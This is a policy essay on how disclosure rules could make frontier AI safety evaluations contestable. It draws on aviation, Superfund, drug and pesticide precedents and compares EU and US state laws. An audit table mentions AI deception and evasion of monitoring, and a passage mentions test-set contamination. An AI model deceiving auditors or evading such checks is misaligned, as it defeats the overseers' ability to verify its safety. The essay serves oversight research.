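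US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first reserved the review of MCAS for itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes Boeing's decision in 2013 not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", because emphasising it could mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests agreed to this, and the committee found no evidence that the employee told the FAA.

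Boeing also had a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, a situation the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The rules did not require Boeing to share the result, and it didn't. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is severe. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained but agreed on the main problem. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Someone checking only whether Boeing had complied with the rules would have found little to object to. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers could miss problems in the same way.

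Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash still happened four months later because the design had not changed. Regulators in China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records, with help from whistleblowers, but only after the two crashes. The records helped explain what had gone wrong and shaped a law that Congress passed in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems and gives the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

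### Paying for a challenger's expert

AIDS activists had to teach themselves virology before researchers would listen, but Americans who live near the most contaminated waste sites can get public money to hire an expert. According to the EPA's *Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program*, the agency's Superfund clean-up programme offers community groups an initial grant of up to $50,000 for a technical adviser of their choice, who explains the reports and proposals and helps residents comment on them.

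*Citizen groups and scientific decisionmaking* (Daley, 2007) compared EPA decisions at waste sites across the country. It tried to adjust for differences in where residents organise, since they may be more likely to do so where the danger is greater. The EPA was more likely to choose clean-up methods that protect health at sites where community advisory groups and groups with grants had formed.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the expert contributed. Organised residents might have influenced the EPA even without the expert, by attending meetings and calling their representatives. The result also shows only that the decisions were influenced, not that they were better, because a more protective clean-up may cost more than the risk justifies.

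Annear, Wells and colleagues (1997) warned in *Review of the United States Environmental Protection Agency Superfund Technical Assistance Grant* that the process of getting a grant could overwhelm first-time applicants. They were advisers paid through the programme, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. A group had to become a nonprofit corporation, keep detailed accounts and cover 20% of the project's cost, which came to $12,500 on top of a full $50,000 grant. Volunteers' time could count towards that share. The limit is still $50,000, as it was in 1997, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half. Only one group per site can hold a grant at a time.

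Even so, $50,000 would pay for a useful review of a system card. The EPA also invites comments on its clean-up proposals, which gives an adviser a way to submit objections. Critics of a system card usually have no equivalent.

### Slower products and stronger regulators

The successes in medicines, pesticides and aviation would be hard to copy for AI models. Toxicologists have used two-year rodent studies for decades, with guidelines on how to run them, so critics of a glyphosate study can say which rule it broke or which standard comparison it omitted. Toxicologists still disagreed for years about what the tumours in those studies meant. AI evaluators have fewer agreed methods, so releasing all their data would probably settle even less.

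Medicines, pesticides and aircraft also stay the same for much longer than AI models. Tamiflu was the same drug in 2014 as when the FDA approved it in 1999, so although the four-year wait for the trial reports did harm, the reports were still useful. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 within months of the one for Astra. An outsider who waited four years for Astra's test records would be studying an outdated model. The records might still be worth having if OpenAI was using the same tests or thresholds, since a flaw in a method can affect every model the company tests with it.

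Roche had to write full trial reports because regulators could refuse to approve its drug. EU law normally bars approval of pesticide ingredients that officials classify as known or presumed human carcinogens, so a successful challenge to the studies of glyphosate could have taken it off the market. AI developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so they have less reason to answer critics before release, when an answer would be most useful.

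Publication is also usually safer in the older fields than in AI. Trial reports may expose patients' private details, so the EMA anonymises them, but removing names would not make transcripts of AI biology and hacking tests safe to publish.

Repeating a rodent study takes two years and hundreds of animals, which is why critics of glyphosate spent so long arguing over old data. But a researcher can often repeat a test of an AI model in days, so outsiders could settle many disputes by running the test again if they had the questions, the settings and the version of the model that the developer tested.

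## Which disclosure requirements make an evaluation contestable

Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "The model does not pose a significant biological risk." An outsider can't dispute this without knowing how the developer tested the model or how much risk it would call significant. Researchers and evaluators have proposed requirements that would make such claims easier to challenge. Each requirement helps meet some of the five conditions, but each also has drawbacks, and developers can get around it.

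### Deciding beforehand what would count

Disclosure rules could require a developer to set its thresholds before it tests the model. Suppose the model beats human experts on three of five biology tests. It counts as dangerous if the developer's threshold is three wins, but not if it is four. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose either conclusion, perhaps without realising it is doing so.

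*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers would state which scores "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. For example, a low score on an easy test can rule an ability out, while a high score on it may only mean that harder tests are needed. To earn full marks, developers would also have to report whether they registered their interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.

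Fixing a threshold in advance makes a claim more testable and has little downside unless the test turns out to be faulty. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers change their interpretation later if they disclose the change. A developer could still evade the requirement by setting the threshold very high or by trying the test in private before registering. The developer could also decide afterwards which models the rule covers, as xAI did with its 50% limit on lying.

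*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The structure lets readers see how much depends on each claim. Suppose a developer makes four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all four, it is only about 66% likely to hold (0.9^4). If any one of them is enough, the chance that all four are false is 1 in 10,000. Readers can't tell which calculation applies from a paragraph that just lists four reassuring facts.

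A good safety case also states what would defeat it. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells two government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk rating if three of five things happen. One is that novices' success rate rises by 30 percentage points with the model's help. Another is that testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. A critic who gets past the safeguards half the time then knows she has met one condition and needs two more.

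Safety cases make evaluations easier to understand and test, but they take specialists a long time to write, and a tidy layout can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A developer could also choose conditions that would defeat the case but that nobody outside the company could observe. Outsiders should be able to detect at least some of these conditions on their own.

### Reporting how the tests went

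STREAM has 28 criteria, covering matters such as the number of questions, the grading, the elicitation, the margin of error and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Only information in the report itself counts towards the criteria, so that readers don't have to search other publications. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. Reed and colleagues used the checklist to review three system cards.

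Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which focus on the circumstances of an evaluation. The cards record who did the evaluation, who chose and paid the evaluators, what access they had, how readers can send corrections, and when the results expire, for instance after substantial further training. On a scale from 0 to 2, the 20 reports they examined averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Compulsory audit cards would therefore add the most information about access and about evaluator selection and pay, where current reports are weakest.

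Both standards grade only the reporting, so a developer could comply fully and still use an easy test, although critics would notice the easy test more readily. Reuel and colleagues object on more practical grounds that such forms duplicate work and that developers have historically made little use of them. A law could fix the low uptake, and software that fills in the form from test records would reduce the work.

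*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. This small addition would have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think, when outsiders couldn't confirm which model they were using. Someone with inside access would still have to check that the company applied the identifiers honestly.

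Raw samples let readers check whether the developer's description of a test is fair. STREAM requires at least one example question and answer, with a note on how typical it is. One example shows how hard the questions are, but finding rare behaviour could take well over a hundred random transcripts. A developer could pick flattering transcripts unless somebody else draws them at random from a complete list.

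### Choices, outside findings and corrections

A reader with all this information may still not notice which parts reflect value judgments. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to maintain a public list of the stages at which developers make such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each developer would add its decisions to the list and explain the principles behind them. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one kept making unusual choices.

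The list would leave decisions to developers, so it could remain usable as the technology changes rapidly. It would mainly improve intelligibility. Developers could easily satisfy it with a sentence such as "we balanced caution against benefit", which explains nothing. The Office would need to reject such answers and add new kinds of decision as they appear.

Publishing outside evaluators' findings without the developer's edits would improve access and testability. SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators. Developers can see its reports early and identify confidential business information, but may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind.

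Evaluators sometimes make mistakes too, so companies need a chance to correct them. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's comments and what the auditor did about them, and including that record in the final report where appropriate. Readers of the outside report on the Hugging Face incident had no such record of OpenAI's comments.

A developer that can't edit a report can still choose a friendly evaluator, allow it very little time or give it a narrow question. It can also avoid having a report written at all. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it promised embedded evaluators a few days later. A rule against editing therefore needs to be paired with a rule about who gets access and for how long.

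A public log of changes and redactions takes little effort to keep and improves access by letting critics see when a developer has moved a threshold or corrected a score. SecureBio promises a time-stamped log of changes to its own practices. Developers could fill a log with vague entries such as "clarified wording". To prevent this, a rule could require the old text beside the new, a reason for each change, and the length and category of each redaction.

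### A plain version that keeps the doubts

Most people will read only a summary. A plain-language summary would best help them understand an evaluation if each sentence pointed to the technical claim behind it, and if the summary had to include the most serious reservation in the full text. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 might have failed the second requirement, because it left out the doubts the company had expressed about a similar model.

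A summary is easy to write, but only someone who has read everything it covers can check whether it is fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a summary of an audit together with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Without this check, a developer could meet a requirement to publish a summary with one that contains only good news.

### A right to an answer, and money to ask the question

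The requirements so far mostly give outsiders better material. They do little for standing or consequence, because a developer could publish everything required and still ignore every objection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* identifies three obstacles for people who find flaws in AI systems: no culture of reporting them, few channels for doing so, and no legal protection for outside testers. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract, without a new law.

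A duty to answer would go further, and might cover any objection that identifies a specific claim and gives evidence against it. The developer would have to publish a reply within, say, 30 working days, and either change the claim or explain why it stands. The EU agencies' point-by-point reply to Portier about glyphosate shows that this is possible even when the two sides still disagree strongly.

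The main problem with requiring developers to answer objections is volume, since anyone with a capable model can now produce hundreds of plausible objections in an afternoon. Page limits would help, as they do in appeal courts, and so would letting the developer answer similar objections together. The most likely way for a developer to evade the requirement is to reply politely without addressing the objection. Challengers would therefore need a right to appeal to a regulator, which would give them standing.

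Funding for challengers would mainly help with intelligibility and testability, because it would pay for experts and new tests. The Superfund grants for communities near waste sites are a possible model. Ten $50,000 grants a year would cost $500,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for one short outside audit. Developers could pay through a levy, but they shouldn't choose who receives the money, or it may go to their gentlest critics. Some grants would fund objections that turn out to be wrong, which is a reason to keep the grants small but not to abolish them.

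### The biology claim, rewritten

Under these requirements, the developer would have to write much more than its original sentence about biological risk. The details below are invented.

| What the developer adds | Requirement that supplies it |
|---|---|
| "We expect that the model would not enable someone with a science degree and $15,000 to make a known dangerous virus." | Minimum reporting: the threat |
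| "Before testing, we told a government institute that we would drop this conclusion unless the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's score was below 60%, the average for science graduates." | Threshold fixed before testing |
| "Version B7 scored 104 out of 200 on laboratory questions (52%, with an interval of 45% to 59%). It had web search and one attempt per question. We had removed most of its training to refuse, and we counted 6 refusals as correct." | Minimum reporting: the methods |
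| "Our conclusion also needs two claims to be true: that novices fail mainly at laboratory work, and that these questions measure that skill." | Safety case |
| "The institute chose 20 transcripts at random. We print them with dangerous details removed." | Raw samples |
| "We compared the model with graduates and not with experts. That was a decision about how cautious to be." | List of value-laden decisions |
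| "An outside evaluator thinks that one attempt per question was too few. Its report is attached, and we did not edit it." | Unedited third-party findings |
| "12 April: we corrected the number of refusals from 4 to 6. The institute has read the two passages we removed and agrees that they do not affect the conclusion." | Log of changes and redactions |
| "In short, the model did worse than science graduates on questions about laboratory work, but the result was close to our limit." | Plain-language layer |
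| "We will publish a reply to any specific objection within 30 working days." | Duty to answer |

A fund wouldn't add to the text, but it could pay a virologist to read it. She would soon find grounds to dispute the conclusion, because three more correct answers would have pushed the top of the interval above 60%, and a second attempt at the 96 missed questions might well have changed the conclusion. The developer could reply that an attacker, unlike an examiner, wouldn't know which of two answers was right. The institute holds all 200 questions and could run the second attempts to see how much they matter.

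She could also challenge the safety case. If novices more often fail because they can't get hold of materials, even a very low score on a test of laboratory knowledge doesn't support its conclusion. The developer may be right on both points, but the argument is now about particular facts and choices rather than the word "significant" in the original sentence.

### Publishing evidence or sending in auditors

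People who agree that outsiders need better evidence disagree about how to provide it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying companies' claims is premature because the claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, and is mainly concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled method for measuring. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more concrete evidence from companies and outside investigators about how models behave and what companies do about it, and that investigators should publish as much of this evidence as they can.

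Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they now do mostly through public documents because sharing details privately with a rival is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join debates about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. They would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

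Brundage and colleagues think public transparency can't be enough. Many important details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret, so they want independent auditors with deep access to inspect whole companies. An auditor who looks only at the best-known product might miss a riskier model the company uses internally. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

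| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system over weeks or a few months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
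| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models and the authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Check continuously for deception, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. METR's team at Anthropic already meets some requirements of the third level, since donors pay for its work and it has continuing access. It doesn't meet others because Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models.

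Each side stands to gain from its proposal. METR's influence depends partly on the reports it publishes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who worked for organisations that might carry out the audits. The arguments are still strong, and they overlap. Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody yet has detailed, agreed criteria for auditing advanced AI, which supports Cotra's point about the order of work. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible and mentions that the report on the Hugging Face incident left out the investigators' prompts and code.

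In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, uses "evidence-laundering" for an assessment whose conclusion relies on facts that the report leaves out. He does not mean the term as an insult. An auditor who writes that "based on private facts, things look ok" may be right, and a regulator or an insurer might reasonably rely on that judgment. But it does not help an outsider who wants to dispute the auditor's reasoning, because she has to trust the auditor as well as the company.

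Where publication is safe, published evidence makes an evaluation easier to contest than an audit does. Accounts of how a company monitors its models or responds to incidents are often safe to publish. Audits are better for tests about weapons, and they are the only way to find things that a company never wrote down, such as an undisclosed training run. Waiting for good standards before starting audits would be a mistake, because developers are releasing powerful models in the meantime. METR's heavily redacted assessment of AI research at Anthropic suggests that both publication and audits are needed, since only another team with inside access could fully check the assessment.

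### Reasons for disclosing less

The most serious objection to detailed disclosure is that it could help someone build a weapon. However, most of what the virologist used in the invented example, such as the refusal rule and the confidence interval, would not help anyone grow a virus. Where a detail is dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public would have to trust the institute on those points, which is a real loss, but the institute has less reason than the developer to want the model released.

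Companies also have secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a leak could save a rival a great deal of money. Few disputes about safety evaluations depend on the details of those algorithms. Elicitation is a harder case, because a critic of a low score needs to know how the company tried to get results from its model, and the company's best methods may be commercially valuable. Developers could at least publish the hours they spent on elicitation and the kinds of tools they used. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disagreements over what to redact from an audit.

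Publishing a test can also make it useless, because models may then be trained on its questions. Evaluators also have to hide questions from the developer whose model they are testing, which is difficult when the questions go through the developer's own service. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their most secret one. SecureBio shares some of its questions, keeps the rest inside the organisation, and compares models' scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the shared questions has probably been trained on them.

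ISED Canada thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because a developer can use even a few to generate similar ones for training. The exact proportion remains unsettled. Once models score too high on a test for it to be useful, evaluators could publish its questions with little loss, and critics could then check past claims.

Developers who disclose more may attract more criticism. This worry is reasonable, since OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident became evidence in California's lawsuit. Reviewers can worsen the problem by giving secretive companies the benefit of the doubt, because a company with something to hide then does better by keeping quiet. But if reviewers assume the worst, their scores lose credibility. Buck recalls that the website AI Lab Watch rated Google poorly on security because it had disclosed little, and that some people at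 Google DeepMind then took the ratings less seriously.

A reviewer could publish two scores, one based on what a company has shown and one giving the reviewer's best guess. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. Setting the same minimum disclosure requirements for all developers would also reduce the disadvantage of being candid, but would not remove it, because a company that looks harder for problems will still have more to report.

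Strict rules might also encourage developers to test less or write more vaguely. Applying the threshold to the whole confidence interval can encourage more testing instead. In the invented example, the whole interval had to be below 60%. A score of 52% on 200 questions gave an interval that ended at 59%, so the model passed. The same score on 50 questions would have given an interval that ended at about 66%, and the model would have failed. A regulator could also discourage vagueness by refusing to count a low-risk claim unless the developer states what would defeat it.

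### Different details for different readers

Many of these replies depend on tiered disclosure, which gives different groups different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, main results, limitations, harmless example questions |
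| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, some details of elicitation |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private sets of questions |

The disclosure tier can depend on the result. A developer might not name a model with a serious unfixed weakness, but could share the details more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether to make information about elicitation public. Many were in favor, but not enough for the group to recommend it.

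Some experts also argue that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The details are less dangerous if the claim is true, and outsiders have a stronger reason to check it. This is a good argument, but if the claim is false, the developer may have published a guide to a dangerous model. An independent body could review the most sensitive parts before publication.

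These tiers come from the companies' own preliminary thinking, and they would keep from the public much of the information that critics most need to challenge a claim about biology. STREAM offers a compromise on threat models, in which the developer publishes the type of attacker, the general route to harm and the ability that would matter, but not a full plan. Somebody other than the developer should also make the final decision about which tier a document belongs in, because a company may see its own embarrassing results as sensitive.

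Tiered access makes a claim contestable only if people with less access can raise objections that those with more access must answer. The virologist in the example saw 20 transcripts, while the institute had all 200 questions. She could contest evidence she wasn't allowed to see if the institute had to consider her objection and publish an answer. Otherwise, the tiers would repeat expert closure by leaving the decision with the people who already had access.

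### How the current laws compare

The EU's Code of Practice already includes several of these requirements, but mostly for the regulator's benefit. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The office might ask for more precise reports.

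Illinois' law takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill, says that the bill gave private parties no right to sue. None of the four sets of rules appears to require a developer to answer an outsider's objection to a safety evaluation.

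| Condition | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (audits from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good for the AI Office; the public gets summaries only where "necessary" | The public gets frameworks and summaries, with redactions | Same published documents as California | Similar documents; the state also gets full audits and the public a redacted summary |
| Intelligibility | Detailed reasons for officials, high-level descriptions for the public | Summaries, with no set level of detail | As in California | As in California, with an audit summary to help |
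| Testability | Good for the AI Office, which gets methods, samples and defeating conditions; poor for the public | Poor, because developers choose the tests and need not publish raw scores | Poor at first, though the new office can make rules | Auditors check compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Standing | Companies that build on a model can complain, and a scientific panel can send alerts; the public complaints tool excludes these duties | Outsiders can send evidence but can't demand a decision; employees can sue over retaliation | The state office and the Attorney General enforce the law | The Attorney General enforces the law; no private right to sue |
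| Consequence | Fines, required changes, and restriction or recall of a model | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | State enforcement against large developers | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
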